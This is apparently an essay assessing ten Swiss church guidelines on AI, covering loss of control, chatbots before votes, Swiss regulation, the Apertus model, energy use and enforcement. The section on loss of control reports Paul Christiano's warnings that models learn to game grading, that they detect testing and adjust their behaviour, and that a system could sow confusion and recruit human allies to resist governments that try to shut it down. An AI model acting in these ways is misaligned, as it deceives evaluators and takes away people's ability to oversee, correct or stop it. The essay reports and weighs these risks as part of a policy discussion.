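Two very different accounts of how much control people will keep appeared in the same week of November 2026. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in the technology. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years because of regulations and safety risks. They define technological determinism more narrowly than historians do, as the view that superintelligence will remove all such obstacles.

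They also take seriously the possibility that AI could automate AI research and so speed up its own development, but they don't think this has happened yet. They say AI has advanced rapidly on tasks where success is easy to verify, which would include that autumn's mathematical proofs, but much less on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had written. Two of the three, Narayanan and Kapoor, had already published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, in April 2025. In it, they compared AI to electricity and the internet and objected to treating it like a separate species.

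Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's research on making AI systems do what people intend, gave that year's Hinton Lectures in Toronto just after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he began with what he called the most important sentence, that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems would be in charge, as humans are today, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that estimate and his view that AI companies should stop their work on algorithms right now.

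*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Christiano worries about how developers train the models. He thinks training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. A model that has learned to do whatever scores well may behave properly only as long as someone can give it a low score.

Kapoor and colleagues consider existing institutions an important source of stability, though in need of serious reform. But rules mainly slow people who follow them. An approval process slows a drug company because the company applies for approval. It would not slow an AI system working against the authorities. In Gibbs (2026), *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Christiano describes how such a system could recruit human allies and turn people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government tried to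 shut it down, people in the street might not know whether the AI, the government or a technology company was to blame, and the system would then be exploiting institutions too.

Kapoor and colleagues could reply that this is a reason to strengthen institutions. They do call for more resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence. They could also say that a takeover would need far more than success at tasks with checkable answers. That is a good reason to doubt the three-year timetable, but a weaker one to dismiss the danger, because the gap they describe may close.

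They count some of the AI industry's strongest critics as determinists because these critics concentrate on slowing the technology down. The label doesn't fit Christiano well. Telling companies to stop would make no sense if technology alone determined history. Even Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), who expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with something like current methods, say in *The Problem* that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can prevent it. So all of them could endorse guideline 4 as a demand, though they disagree about how long people will be able to meet it.

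Christiano's 10% is a personal judgement that nobody can check as they would a failure rate, but it matters even if it is inaccurate. Swiss rules call for countermeasures at an existing nuclear power station if the calculated risk of damage to the reactor core exceeds one in 10,000 a year. If Christiano's estimate were a hundred times too high, the true figure would be one in 1,000, still ten times that threshold and for a much worse accident.

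### Loss of control in the guidelines

None of the ten headlines mentions a system that acts against the people who run it. The closest statement is the churches' principle, which Kathpress quotes, that technology must neither control people nor put them under guardianship. An AI takeover would violate this principle, but so would a camera monitoring staff in their break room, and the churches more likely had surveillance and paternalism in mind. The "limits" in guideline 9 apply to digital power, which at present means the power of companies and governments.

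The omission hardly matters for the practical rules, because a parish council can't do anything about a takeover. It matters more for the churches' contribution to public debate, where readers who take guideline 4 as a statement of fact could be misled into thinking that people will stay in charge whatever happens.

The German Catholic bishops addressed the problem more directly in September. Kathpress' *Deutsche Bischöfe* (2026) reports that their chairman, Heiner Wilmer, said people must always remain able to follow and correct AI decisions. This is difficult to ensure. Christiano told his audience that AI systems can detect when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour to what the tester seems to want. An official who reviews a hundred decisions may therefore learn only how the system decides when it detects signs of a review.

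The bishops also said that AI is neither an accelerant of disaster nor a messianic saviour. That tone is sensible for a pastoral message, but the statement doesn't indicate how likely a disaster is. Without agreeing on Christiano's numbers, the Swiss churches could have added to guideline 4 or 9 that nobody should build a system that people can't stop.

### Democracy or the workplace?

Guideline 6 is *Mitbestimmung muss geschützt bleiben* ("*Mitbestimmung* must stay protected"). *Mitbestimmung* can mean having a say in politics or in a firm. The wording suggests politics, because Swiss employees have little *Mitbestimmung* to protect. In 1976 voters rejected a trade-union initiative that would have given employees a share in company decisions. Under the Participation Act of 1993, staff in private firms have a right to information, and to consultation on a few matters such as workplace safety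 and mass redundancies, but the employer usually makes the final decision. Swiss voters, by contrast, decide on laws and constitutional amendments several times a year.

The churches are therefore probably referring mainly to democracy, but the headline could also cover the workplace, and the principle about control and guardianship applies to both.

As employers, the churches can act on the workplace reading at once. Suppose a large parish buys software that plans the hours of its sextons and organists. It schedules one sexton to work every Saturday evening, and the administrator says the system planned it that way. Even if the plan is fair, the sexton has lost her say, because nobody she can talk to made the decision. The parish could let staff help choose the software and give a named person the power to change its plans. It could also give staff representatives a veto over high-risk systems,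 as Augsburg does, without waiting for a new law.

Wilmer would go further, saying that algorithms must not decide on access to work, education or medical treatment. A program that sorts job applications can come close to deciding if the person in charge reads only the first ten.

### Chatbots before a vote

Voters need correct information to have a say, and a chatbot can misinform them about how to vote or what they are voting on. The Vatican's *Magnifica humanitas* treats truth as a common good and discusses democracy under that heading.

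Voting logistics are fairly simple in Switzerland. The authorities register voters automatically and post them their ballot papers weeks ahead with an official booklet of explanations, so voters can find out how to vote by looking in the envelope. A chatbot could still get a local detail wrong, such as the deadline for dropping the envelope at the town hall or whether the voter has to sign the polling card. In some places, an unsigned card makes the vote invalid.

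Chatbots probably pose a greater risk when they explain what a Swiss vote is about than when they explain how to cast it. A voter in a small commune may face two federal proposals, a cantonal tax law and a loan for a new school on the same Sunday. Hardly anyone outside the commune has written about the school, and chatbots are least reliable where their training data are thin. They can also get Swiss procedure wrong. When opponents of a new law collect signatures and force a referendum, they want people to vote No, because the question on the ballot is whether to accept the law. If a chatbot tells a voter who opposes the law to "support the referendum" by voting Yes, she may vote for the law by mistake.

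Swiss law protects voters against bad information mainly when it comes from the state. In 2016 voters narrowly rejected an initiative on the taxation of married couples after the Federal Council had told them that about 80,000 two-income couples were at a disadvantage. The real number was about 454,000. In 2019 the Federal Supreme Court annulled the vote under Article 34 of the Federal Constitution, which protects citizens' freedom to form an opinion. It had never annulled a nationwide vote before. If a chatbot had given users the same wrong number in private conversations, it would have been very hard to prove how many had read it. Courts also annul votes because of misinformation from private sources only in exceptional cases.

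Chatbots can also persuade people. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with language models and found that methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The most persuasive models made many factual claims in their replies. This would be a problem before a Swiss vote on pension funding, for example, because few people would check all the figures a chatbot gave them.

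Chatbots could still be useful to voters. The official booklet is dry, and a good explanation in simple German could help a young or newly naturalised citizen to take part at all, which guideline 6 also protects. A parish that runs a discussion evening before a vote could let people use a chatbot to understand the booklet, as long as the booklet is available too. Swiss researchers could also test chatbots' answers before a federal vote, in several languages and for communes of different sizes.

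### Who holds digital power

Guideline 9 is titled *Digitale Macht braucht Grenzen und Teilhabe* ("Digital power needs limits and participation"). Laws can set the limits. *Teilhabe* means a share in access and benefits, which requires that people other than the present owners have something of their own.

In his encyclical, Pope Leo writes that states used to steer innovation, but private and often transnational actors with more resources than many governments now drive it (Hallo Wippingen's German extract, *Auszug aus der Enzyklika Magnifica Humanitas*, 2026). He contrasts the Tower of Babel with the rebuilding of Jerusalem's walls. The rebuilding suits guideline 9 well because, in the Book of Nehemiah, many families and trades each repair a stretch of the wall, some of them opposite their own houses.

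Very few companies build the leading AI models. The American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer the strongest models, and Chinese companies offer the best ones that anyone can download. These companies depend on others. Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC needs machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Control within the companies is also concentrated. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes in its parent company although they own much less than half of the shares. At OpenAI, a foundation appoints the directors of the business. Swiss citizens have no vote in how these companies are run unless they buy shares, and even buying shares usually doesn't give them one.

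### What Swiss law sets and plans

Switzerland has no general law on AI, but existing laws apply, including data protection law. Swiss companies that sell AI systems in the European Union must also follow the EU's AI Act. On 12 February 2025 the Federal Council decided against copying that act. It wants to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which Switzerland signed in March 2025, and to change Swiss law only as far as ratification requires, sector by sector where possible. The Federal Department of Justice and Police was to prepare a bill for public consultation by the end of 2026, covering transparency, data protection, non-discrimination and supervision. The bill would then go through consultation, parliamentary debate and possibly a referendum, so new duties are unlikely to apply before about 2028.

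The convention obliges states to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it does not cover national defence. It applies fully to public authorities and private parties acting for them, while states have more freedom in how they deal with other private companies. A cantonal office that uses AI to assess benefit claims would therefore face clear duties. The convention might have little effect on a chatbot company in California, although guideline 9 is aimed at such companies.

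The Lucerne ethicist Peter Kirchschläger considers such an approach too weak. In the subtitle of his lecture *Digitalisierung und «künstliche Intelligenz»* (Kirchschläger, 2024), he asks whether machines or people are in control, and he wants the law to ensure that people are. He calls AI "data-based systems" because he thinks the machines lack intelligence. He proposes requiring developers and users to respect human rights at every stage, from design to use, and creating a United Nations agency to supervise AI, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. According to *Op-Ed* (Kirchschlaeger, 2026), Pope Francis supported both proposals, and Pope Leo has continued that support by calling for global regulation and independent, effective oversight.

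Human rights are a good basis for binding rules because most states have already accepted them in treaties, so nobody has to negotiate a new ethics first. They also fit the churches' conviction about dignity, and people who don't share the churches' theology can accept them too. But human rights can conflict. A rule against manipulative chatbots protects freedom of thought but restricts freedom of expression, and somebody has to decide how far to protect each. An international agency would need powerful members to admit its inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency has had successes, but it couldn't stop North Korea from expelling its inspectors and building a bomb.

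Economiesuisse, the Swiss business federation, opposes a Swiss version of the EU's AI Act and prefers specific rules where the law has gaps. The argument is that a small country with strict rules of its own loses companies and products without changing what AI companies in California do. The EU's experience gives this some support. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the act's rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready.

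Strict rules can also harm the people they are meant to protect. Kapoor and colleagues criticise bans on legal advice from AI as an attempt to preserve the status quo. If a tenant can't afford a lawyer, such a ban protects her from a chatbot's mistakes but may leave her with no advice when she faces her landlord.

This objection is stronger against rules that burden every user and small firm than against rules for the few companies that hold most of the power. The AI Act imposes extra duties on models whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, so almost everyone else is exempt from those duties. Such a threshold will miss some dangerous models as training becomes more efficient, so lawmakers would have to revise it. But a narrow rule is compatible with the light approach that Economiesuisse wants for ordinary businesses, and it addresses "digital power" more directly than a rule for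 small users would. Switzerland could hardly enforce it alone, which is Kirchschläger's best argument for an international agency.

### Apertus, a public language model

In Kathpress' *EU-Bischofskommission* (2026), the Catholic bishops of the EU call for regulation and say that Europe should also strengthen its own digital capacity and help shape research and development. Switzerland has already tried this with a language model.

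The two federal institutes of technology, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in Lugano published the AI model Apertus (Latin for "open") in September 2025. The team also published its training methods and documented the training data so that others can reproduce the work, whereas many companies release a finished model but keep its data and methods secret. The team left out websites whose owners had objected to AI crawlers, even if they objected only after the text had been collected. The first version came in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

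A common rule of thumb estimates the number of calculations needed to train a model as six times its number of parameters times the number of pieces of text it is trained on. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion pieces, so the estimate is roughly 6 × 10²⁴ calculations. That is a little under the threshold in the AI Act and far fewer than companies have used to train their leading models.

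The weakness of Apertus is its performance, which at release was roughly on a par with open models from 2024 and well behind the best commercial chatbots. A parish secretary who tries both will probably go back to the commercial one. Apertus is more attractive for particular purposes. About 40% of its training text was in languages other than English, including Swiss German and Romansh, which has perhaps 60,000 speakers and is of little commercial interest to large companies. A Romansh parish in the Surselva valley could have a developer adapt the model to its own hymns and prayers, and nobody could withdraw it afterwards.

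Apertus also doesn't make Switzerland independent, because the supercomputer that trained it runs on Nvidia chips. Ordinary citizens share in it mainly through the taxes that pay for it and through parliament, which approves the budget for the two institutes. This *Teilhabe* is limited, but it is more than they have at OpenAI.

The two halves of guideline 9 can conflict when a model becomes very capable. Publishing a model gives everyone a share in it, but nobody can later take it back or make every user respect limits. This hardly matters for Apertus, because stronger models are freely available, but it would matter a great deal for a model of the kind Christiano fears. Kapoor and colleagues expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to prepare for misuse instead of relying on keeping the technology in a few hands. The churches would have to decide which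 half of their guideline takes priority, because the headline doesn't settle it.

### What a parish's chatbot uses

Guideline 8, *Ökologische Verantwortung gilt auch digital* ("Ecological responsibility applies in the digital world too"), is easier to test with numbers. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's consumption and about seven times Switzerland's. It expected this to more than double to about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. Most of the electricity in 2024 went to uses other than AI, such as websites and stored files, but AI accounts for much of the growth.

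A single request typically uses very little electricity. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini chatbot used 0.24 watt-hours, and OpenAI's Sam Altman gave a figure of 0.34 for an average ChatGPT query. Both figures come from the companies themselves, exclude training, and predate today's models, which often reason at length before they answer. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a request with a very long document attached could use around 40 watt-hours.

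Suppose five people in a parish office each send 20 prompts a day on 220 working days. That makes 22,000 prompts a year. At 0.3 watt-hours each, they use 6.6 kilowatt-hours, about as much as a 2,000-watt fan heater uses in a little over three hours.

A stone church with an oil boiler might burn 5,000 litres a year, or about 50,000 kilowatt-hours. Consumption varies greatly with the building and how often people use it, but on these assumptions heating the church takes over 7,000 times as much energy as the office's chatbot use. Even if every prompt took 40 watt-hours, as it might if the staff had agents working through long files all day, a year of prompts would take 880 kilowatt-hours, less than 2% of the energy used for heating.

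By a common rule of thumb, lowering the temperature by one degree saves about 6% of heating energy. Here that would be 3,000 kilowatt-hours, enough for about 450 years of ordinary prompts. For a parish concerned about the climate, heating the church to 18 degrees for a choir practice of twelve people therefore matters more than using a chatbot.

Generating video takes much more electricity. James O'Donnell and Casey Crownhart reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2025 that one model used nearly a kilowatt-hour to generate a five-second clip. Seven such clips for the youth group's Instagram account would use as much electricity as the office's prompts do in a year. Making a new laptop typically emits 200 kilograms or more of carbon dioxide, so replacing a parish's computers early to run AI features causes more emissions than its prompts do.

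Training also takes a lot of energy at once. The Apertus team estimated that the main training run of its larger model used about 5 gigawatt-hours, enough to heat a hundred such churches for a year, though the supercomputer in Lugano runs on hydropower and is cooled with lake water. If many people use the model, each accounts for a small share of that energy, but a model that hardly anyone uses is wasteful, even if it is public and Swiss.

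Total energy use may also be unacceptable even if each prompt uses little. In Ireland, data centres used 22% of metered electricity in 2024, and people nearby have to put up with the new power lines whether or not they use chatbots. A parish can do little about this by counting prompts. Church pension funds probably have more influence, since most pension funds hold shares in large technology companies, and shareholders can ask those companies to publish comparable energy figures for each model and their electricity sources.

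## Whether the guidelines can change church practice

According to guideline 4, technology doesn't write history, which leaves open who does. In guideline 10, *Wir, die Schweizer Kirchen, gestalten die KI-Revolution gemeinsam* ("We, the Swiss churches, are shaping the AI revolution together"), the churches give part of the answer by offering to help.

### What guideline 10 commits the churches to

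The German present tense can also refer to the future, so the sentence could mean "we will shape". As a description of the present, it would be a great exaggeration, because Swiss churches don't train leading models or write AI laws. It makes more sense as a statement of intent, but the headline doesn't specify what the churches intend to do. Neither the headline nor the press reports mention a training programme, shared software, a joint working group or a date for revising the text. Réformés.ch describes the guidelines as offering *repères* (points of reference).

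The ten guidelines could easily have included a review date. The Evangelische Landeskirche in Württemberg, a Protestant regional church in Germany, at least commits to adapting its own AI guideline to technical and social developments when necessary. But "when necessary" makes revisions easy to put off, and a fixed month each year would be better for a technology that changes this fast.

Swiss churches had already begun some practical work on AI. According to reformiert., the umbrella association Diakonie Schweiz gave church social workers and other staff extensive AI training in the months before April 2026, covering data protection risks and energy use. Mavrias was helping Zurich's Reformed church write its own digital rules and had built a prototype chatbot that answers questions about Zurich church law and cites its sources. At the October conference, Simeon Stiefel of the Evangelical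 Alliance was to lead a workshop on a traffic-light system. The Evangelisch-reformierte Kirche Schweiz advertised the workshop as leading "from the guardrail to the prototype". The system presumably sorts uses of AI into permitted, doubtful and forbidden. This would be more useful to a parish secretary than any of the ten headlines, but each participant could attend only two of the seven workshops.

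All of these projects started before the guidelines appeared, so they aren't evidence that guideline 10 has had an effect. The guideline could add cooperation, which it calls for with the word "together". Someone has to read the contract for each AI program, find out where the data go and repeat the work when the terms change. Small churches can't do that, and it would be wasteful for every cantonal church to do it separately. Even without agreeing about the sacraments, the five bodies could pay two or three specialists to keep one list of vetted programs for everyone.

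### Who could make the guidelines binding

The guidelines aren't binding by themselves. Christian Daily International calls the confidentiality rule a prohibition, and criminal law does require secrecy of clergy, whatever their churches publish. But a parish employee who ignores guideline 5 or 8 breaks no rule unless an employer or a church authority has made that guideline mandatory.

In the Reformed churches, the cantonal churches have this authority. A synod could pass a regulation, or the church's executive could issue a directive. The directive might not cover everyone, though. In Zurich, for example, the cantonal church employs the pastors, while the parishes employ the secretaries and sextons. The results will probably vary a good deal. Schlag told reformiert. that the Reformed don't claim a monopoly on interpretation as the Catholic Church does, and that many things are possible for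 them to begin with.

Under canon 455, the Bishops' Conference can make law only where general church law or Rome authorises it, and then only with a two-thirds majority and Rome's approval. So the practical route for Catholics is through the bishops of the six dioceses. But a bishop's decree applies mainly to clergy and the lay theologians who work with his mandate, not to the parish staff whom the church corporations employ.

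In 2022, Bishop Joseph Maria Bonnemain of Chur and the cantonal church corporations signed a code of conduct on the abuse of power and sexual exploitation, and they expected all staff to sign it too. The churches could ask staff to sign the AI guidelines in the same way. But staff may refuse to sign a code that makes specific demands. A group of conservative priests refused to sign the Chur code because they thought that some passages on sexuality contradicted Catholic teaching.

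The Christian Catholic Church has the shortest route from guidelines to practice because it has one bishop and one synod. Free churches differ widely. The Salvation Army has ranks and a headquarters that can give orders, whereas the elders of an independent congregation could adopt all ten guidelines in one evening and then ignore them, and no outside body would check. The Evangelical Alliance has so far relied on invitation. When it published its working paper on AI in 2025, it invited congregations and Christian organisations to develop their own guidelines, according to the Christian website jesus.ch. The Alliance's president, Beat Ungricht, said they could deal with AI now or wait until it overran them.

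Article 321d of the Swiss Code of Obligations allows private employers to instruct staff on how to do their work, so a free church or a church aid agency could immediately make the guidelines binding on its employees. Public-law parishes have similar powers. Volunteers, who visit the sick and often write the newsletter, have no employment contract, so a parish would have to ask them to sign a commitment to follow the guidelines.

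The Swiss national bodies can mostly only invite others to follow their guidelines, but a church with direct authority can go further. In Württemberg, the regional church's guideline applies immediately to all its own areas of work and to contractors who develop or introduce AI for it. The church only invites affiliated institutions to follow the guideline.

### How churches use AI now

The only figures on Swiss clergy come from the survey that Réformés.ch reported on 29 September 2026, the first on AI among Reformed pastors and deacons in French-speaking Switzerland. Half of the participants habitually use AI for biblical research and 90% never use it for spiritual care, but on the whole they agreed on little.

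The published summary doesn't include the number of participants or how the organisers recruited them. With 100 randomly chosen participants, the margin of error would be about six percentage points for the 90% figure and ten for the figure of half. If participants chose themselves, the error could be larger, because people who love or hate AI are more likely to answer a questionnaire about it. Some pastors may also be reluctant to admit that they consult a chatbot about a parishioner. Still, the gap between the two uses is so wide that a better survey would probably still find it.

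Schlag's team in Zurich interviewed 20 people in leading church positions, including pastors and staff of church departments. The interviews were very probably the Swiss part of a research project that also covered Germany and the United States. Schlag says the group was rather keen on AI and very aware of its possibilities and dangers. He assumes church administrators now use it about as much as their counterparts in companies do, for example in communications. He sees the most reluctance in parish councils and thinks the members' age or traditional attitudes may play a part.

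Twenty interviews can show how people reason, but not how common their views are, especially when the interviewees are unusually interested in the subject. The remark about parish councils also rests partly on what pastors say about them. If it is right, it matters a great deal, because parish councils would have to adopt the guidelines. A sceptical council might welcome the guidelines as a reason to ban AI altogether. Its secretary would then probably keep using a free chatbot on her own phone, which is worse for data protection than an approved program on the office computer.

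For *A Lack of Agency* (2025), from the German part of the project, researchers at the University of Würzburg interviewed 23 church leaders and experts by video between January and March 2024. Seventeen were Protestant and six Catholic, all chosen because they considered themselves experienced in digital matters. Most accepted AI for administration and resisted it in pastoral work. "Preaching? No. Pastoral care? No," said one, who couldn't imagine a robot folding its hands and praying for him or her. The researchers were more struck by how few of these supposed enthusiasts were exploring what AI might change in the church, which is the lack of agency in the title. One interviewee complained that "we are ethically lagging behind", apparently meaning the church as an institution.

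These interviews took place when chatbots were much weaker and hardly anyone used an AI agent to work through office files. The leaders' objections to AI in pastoral care may well still hold, since they concern what only a human being can do, but their expectation that AI would not transform their work is probably less reliable now.

DiRK 2026 is by far the largest study. It is the second survey on digitalisation in the churches by the Macromedia University and VRK, an insurer that serves the churches. idw's *Große „Kirche und KI“-Studie* (2026) announced the detailed results on 13 October, the day after the Swiss guidelines appeared. Holger Sievert's team surveyed more than 7,000 church members and employees in Germany. Sievert concludes that the churches now use generative AI but lack a strategy for it and targeted training.

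The announcement contains no percentages, so it doesn't show how many pastors or administrators use AI, or for what. A sample of 7,000 isn't necessarily representative, and ordinary members may answer very differently from staff. The full report breaks the results down by age, denomination and occupation, which should help. German regional churches have more central staff than most Swiss ones, so their lack of a strategy doesn't prove that Swiss churches lack one, but it would be surprising if small Swiss parishes were better prepared.

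### Where the guidelines would change something

Current practice is closest to the guidelines in pastoral care. If nine in ten French-speaking Reformed clergy never use AI for it, guideline 2 and the confidentiality rule don't require them to change how they do it. The others can still ask a chatbot for psalms about grief, but any who describe a family's quarrel to it have to stop.

Office work would have to change more. reformiert. lists summaries, minutes and budgets among the common uses of AI, with tools from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Almost any of these documents can contain something confidential, although churches often treat administration as the harmless part of AI use.

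Clergy who use AI for biblical research would have to check its answers if they followed guideline 5. They are better prepared for this than most users. Reformed pastors have usually studied Greek and Hebrew, so they can look up a word to check the chatbot's explanation. They can also consult a commentary, though they may not do so when they are short of time.

Confirmation classes are a less obvious case. According to Mavrias, programs that turn a lesson's message into a modern song are very popular there. Guideline 3 doesn't rule them out. Teenagers who argue about the words and leave the tune to the software still do the part that the class is for, but those who only type "song about forgiveness" hardly think about forgiveness.

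The hardest conflict may arise in work with migrants, where reformiert. mentions interpreting programs as a useful aid. Suppose a pastor visits a Tigrinya-speaking woman who wants to talk about what happened to her on her way to Switzerland. An interpreting app is an AI system, so the confidentiality rule, read literally, forbids it. The pastor could bring a human interpreter, but the woman may know every Tigrinya speaker in town and prefer that none of them hear her story. A strict ban could leave her with nobody to talk to. The churches could allow an approved app that stores nothing, if she agrees. This is also a good reason to have the joint list of vetted programs, because the pastor can't assess the app during the visit.

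Most of the other guidelines are too general for anyone to say easily what would count as a change. A parish could hardly tell whether it had violated "People are more than their data", for example. The Evangelische Agentur der Landeskirche Hannovers' *Leitlinien zum verantwortungsvollen Einsatz der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2026), written for a single church agency, begins with a rule that is easier to check. It requires a clear and legitimate purpose whenever an AI system processes data. A manager can ask a colleague what the purpose is and see whether the colleague can name one.

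### Do voluntary guidelines change behaviour?

Critics have long complained that ethical guidelines on AI are too vague to change anything. In 2019, Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena of ETH Zurich examined 84 sets of guidelines and found that they converged on a few principles, such as transparency and privacy, but differed on what the principles meant and how to apply them. The Swiss guidelines leave similar room for interpretation. One parish might label every notice written with a chatbot's help, while a neighbouring parish discloses chatbot use only when asked, and both could claim to follow guideline 5.

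In November 2026, Kathpress reported that Kirchschläger, who wants binding law, had accused technology companies of "ethicswashing", or publishing ethical principles to look responsible. He was not talking about the churches, which have less to gain from this because they don't sell AI. But a parish council can deceive itself in a similar way if it discusses the guidelines for an evening and feels that it has dealt with AI.

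Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether a code of ethics influences decisions. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers short scenarios that called for an ethical decision, and asked some participants to consider the code of ethics of the ACM, the main association of computer scientists. Those participants decided no differently from the others. The scenarios were hypothetical, and working under a code for years may affect decisions differently than reading it once, but most church employees will probably read the ten guidelines once at most.

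In another experiment, published in 2008, Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely reported that students who had just tried to recall the Ten Commandments didn't cheat on a paid test, whereas students who had recalled ten books did. In 2018, Bruno Verschuere and colleagues published a replication by many laboratories, with 4,674 participants in the main analysis. Recalling the commandments made no detectable difference to cheating. Journalists who called the Swiss text "ten commandments" may have made it more memorable, but reminding people of a moral text doesn't seem to be enough to change their behaviour.

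Enforcing a code of conduct appears to matter more than simply having one. Jennifer Kish-Gephart, David Harrison and Linda Treviño (2010) pooled about thirty years of research on unethical decisions at work. After they accounted for other influences, having a code had no detectable effect, while enforcing one was associated with fewer unethical choices. Companies that enforce their codes may also be better run in other ways, so this doesn't prove that enforcement was the cause. Still, it suggests that a parish would achieve more by naming one person to answer questions and follow up mistakes than by just displaying the guidelines.

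Churches have one advantage over technology companies in putting principles into practice. The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argued in 2019 that principles work better in medicine than in AI development because doctors share the aim of helping patients, have long professional traditions and answer to professional bodies and courts. AI developers mostly lack these. Pastors are more like doctors, because they promise at ordination to keep confidences and their church can discipline them if they don't. Their professional duties therefore support principles about pastoral care, but not those about the parish newsletter.

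Supporters of voluntary guidelines can also reply that shared norms prepare the way for binding rules. The Swiss Academy of Medical Sciences, for example, is a private foundation and can't make law, but the Swiss Medical Association includes many of the academy's ethical guidelines in its professional code, which binds its members. A federal ordinance on organ transplants also refers to the academy's guidelines for establishing that a donor is dead. In the European Union, an expert group appointed by the Commission published voluntary ethics guidelines for AI in 2019, and the AI Act later made some of their requirements, such as human oversight, legally binding for high-risk systems.

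In both cases, an institution with power took up the voluntary text. Many other guidelines were never taken up, and people rarely cite those. Within the churches, a synod or a bishop would need to take up the AI guidelines, and staff would need training to understand the result. Outside the churches, the next opportunity is the consultation on the federal AI bill, in which any organisation may submit an opinion. The five bodies have already agreed on a text, so they can write a joint submission more quickly, but they would have to turn "digital power needs limits" into a proposal about a particular article of the bill.

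### Reactions since October

The guidelines appear to have drawn few published reactions. The coverage consists almost entirely of news reports that repeat the press statement and quote the same leaders. Kathpress drew partly on a report by the Swiss Catholic site kath.ch, and Kenny partly on the Keystone-SDA agency. Métreau's article appeared on 21 October, the day after the planned presentation in Zurich, but it was last updated on 13 October, so it contains no response from the audience. No politician, technology company or secular ethicist seems to have commented publicly, and no synod or diocese seems to have announced that it will adopt the text.

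Eight weeks is a short time for churches, whose synods typically meet only a few times a year. Some parish councils and staff meetings have surely discussed the guidelines without press coverage. Even so, the AI Jesus in Lucerne, an avatar on a screen in a confessional, attracted far more attention, with coverage worldwide. People could object to what the avatar did, but the ten headlines give them little to object to. The rule most likely to annoy people, the ban on entering anything told in confidence into any AI system, received a single clause in one English-language report.

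## How the text compares with other church statements on AI

Several churches published texts on AI in 2026. Pope Leo XIV wrote an encyclical about it in May, the Catholic bishops of the EU issued a declaration a week after the Swiss guidelines appeared, and the Austrian bishops adopted rules for their own church in November. Some of these texts contain clearer rules or political demands than the ten Swiss headlines, but none has the support of both Catholics and free churches.

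### The Evangelical Alliance's working paper

One of the five Swiss bodies had supported a much longer text the year before, the Schweizerische Evangelische Allianz's 77-page working paper *Gemeinde & Digitalisierung* (2025). A project group wrote it together with CornerStone, a think tank of the SALZ foundation. Two of the seven authors are theologians, one of whom was also studying computer science. The others work in software, IT, business consulting and futures research. The Protestant Church in Switzerland does not appear in the imprint.

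The paper covers how AI works, theology, ethics, data protection and copyright, with examples for different jobs in a congregation, according to jesus.ch's *Zwischen Enthusiasmus und Schwarzmalerei*, which announced it on 27 March 2025. The group also planned shorter versions for pastors, leaders and staff, presumably because the 77-page paper is too long for most volunteers.

In the resulting leaflet, the Schweizerische Evangelische Allianz tells congregations to check AI output and to prefer tools that show their sources. It also advises them to label AI content, although Swiss law didn't require this outside academic work in 2025. It suggests using AI for translation, graphics, rotas, transcription and song ideas. Transcription is hard to reconcile with the leaflet's ban on giving AI people's names, since almost any recording of a church meeting contains names.

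In *Gemeinde & Digitalisierung*, Wolf, Krebs and colleagues (2025) look for a "third way" between enthusiasm and gloom. The theological part consists of eleven theses. They argue that God made human beings in his image and put them in charge of creation, and that the ability to build AI reflects this. They see programming languages as a weaker form of the gift that Adam used when he named the animals. But they also hold that human beings are fallen and so will use AI to harm one another. In the last thesis, they allude to the parable in which a frightened servant buries his master's money instead of putting it to work, and they conclude that Christians shouldn't bury AI either.

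The parable helps only if God wants people to use AI. A critic would dispute that, since people also used God-given abilities to build nuclear weapons. The group accepts that tools could always do both good and harm, but the parable doesn't help anyone decide which ones not to use.

Wolf and colleagues also state that AI won't be able to seize power on its own, because it remains dependent on human input and monitoring. They consider misuse by people the greater risk. The leaflet's reason is that the Bible describes a different future. Neither reason is convincing. AI agents don't need constant supervision, so people have to make an effort to keep monitoring them. And a Christian who believes that God will bring history to its end can still expect terrible things to happen first, like the many described in the Book of Revelation.

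The Evangelical Alliance may well have signed guideline 4, "It is not technology that writes history", as a statement of fact, while another of the five bodies could read it as a demand that people keep control. This ambiguity must have made the guideline easier to agree on.

The Alliance stands behind both the working paper and the joint guidelines, and Simeon Stiefel, who co-wrote the paper, was to lead the workshop on the traffic-light system in Zurich. But nobody involved seems to have said publicly that the paper influenced the guidelines. Both texts advise keeping sensitive information out of AI systems, but most churches that write about AI give this advice, so the agreement is weak evidence of influence. The texts also differ in their theology, as the paper emphasizes what human beings can create, whereas the guidelines begin with God addressing human beings.

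Some of the headlines are closer to *10 Regeln für die digitale Welt*, a set of rules by academics from Austria, Germany and Switzerland. Rule 3 calls for leisure and "analogue" encounters, much like guideline 2, and rule 5 opposes destroying nature for the sake of technical progress, much like guideline 8. The Evangelisch-reformierte Kirche Schweiz scheduled a lecture on these rules for its October conference, so people in the church knew them, but it is unclear whether anyone had them in mind when drafting the guidelines.

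### The German memorandum of 2021

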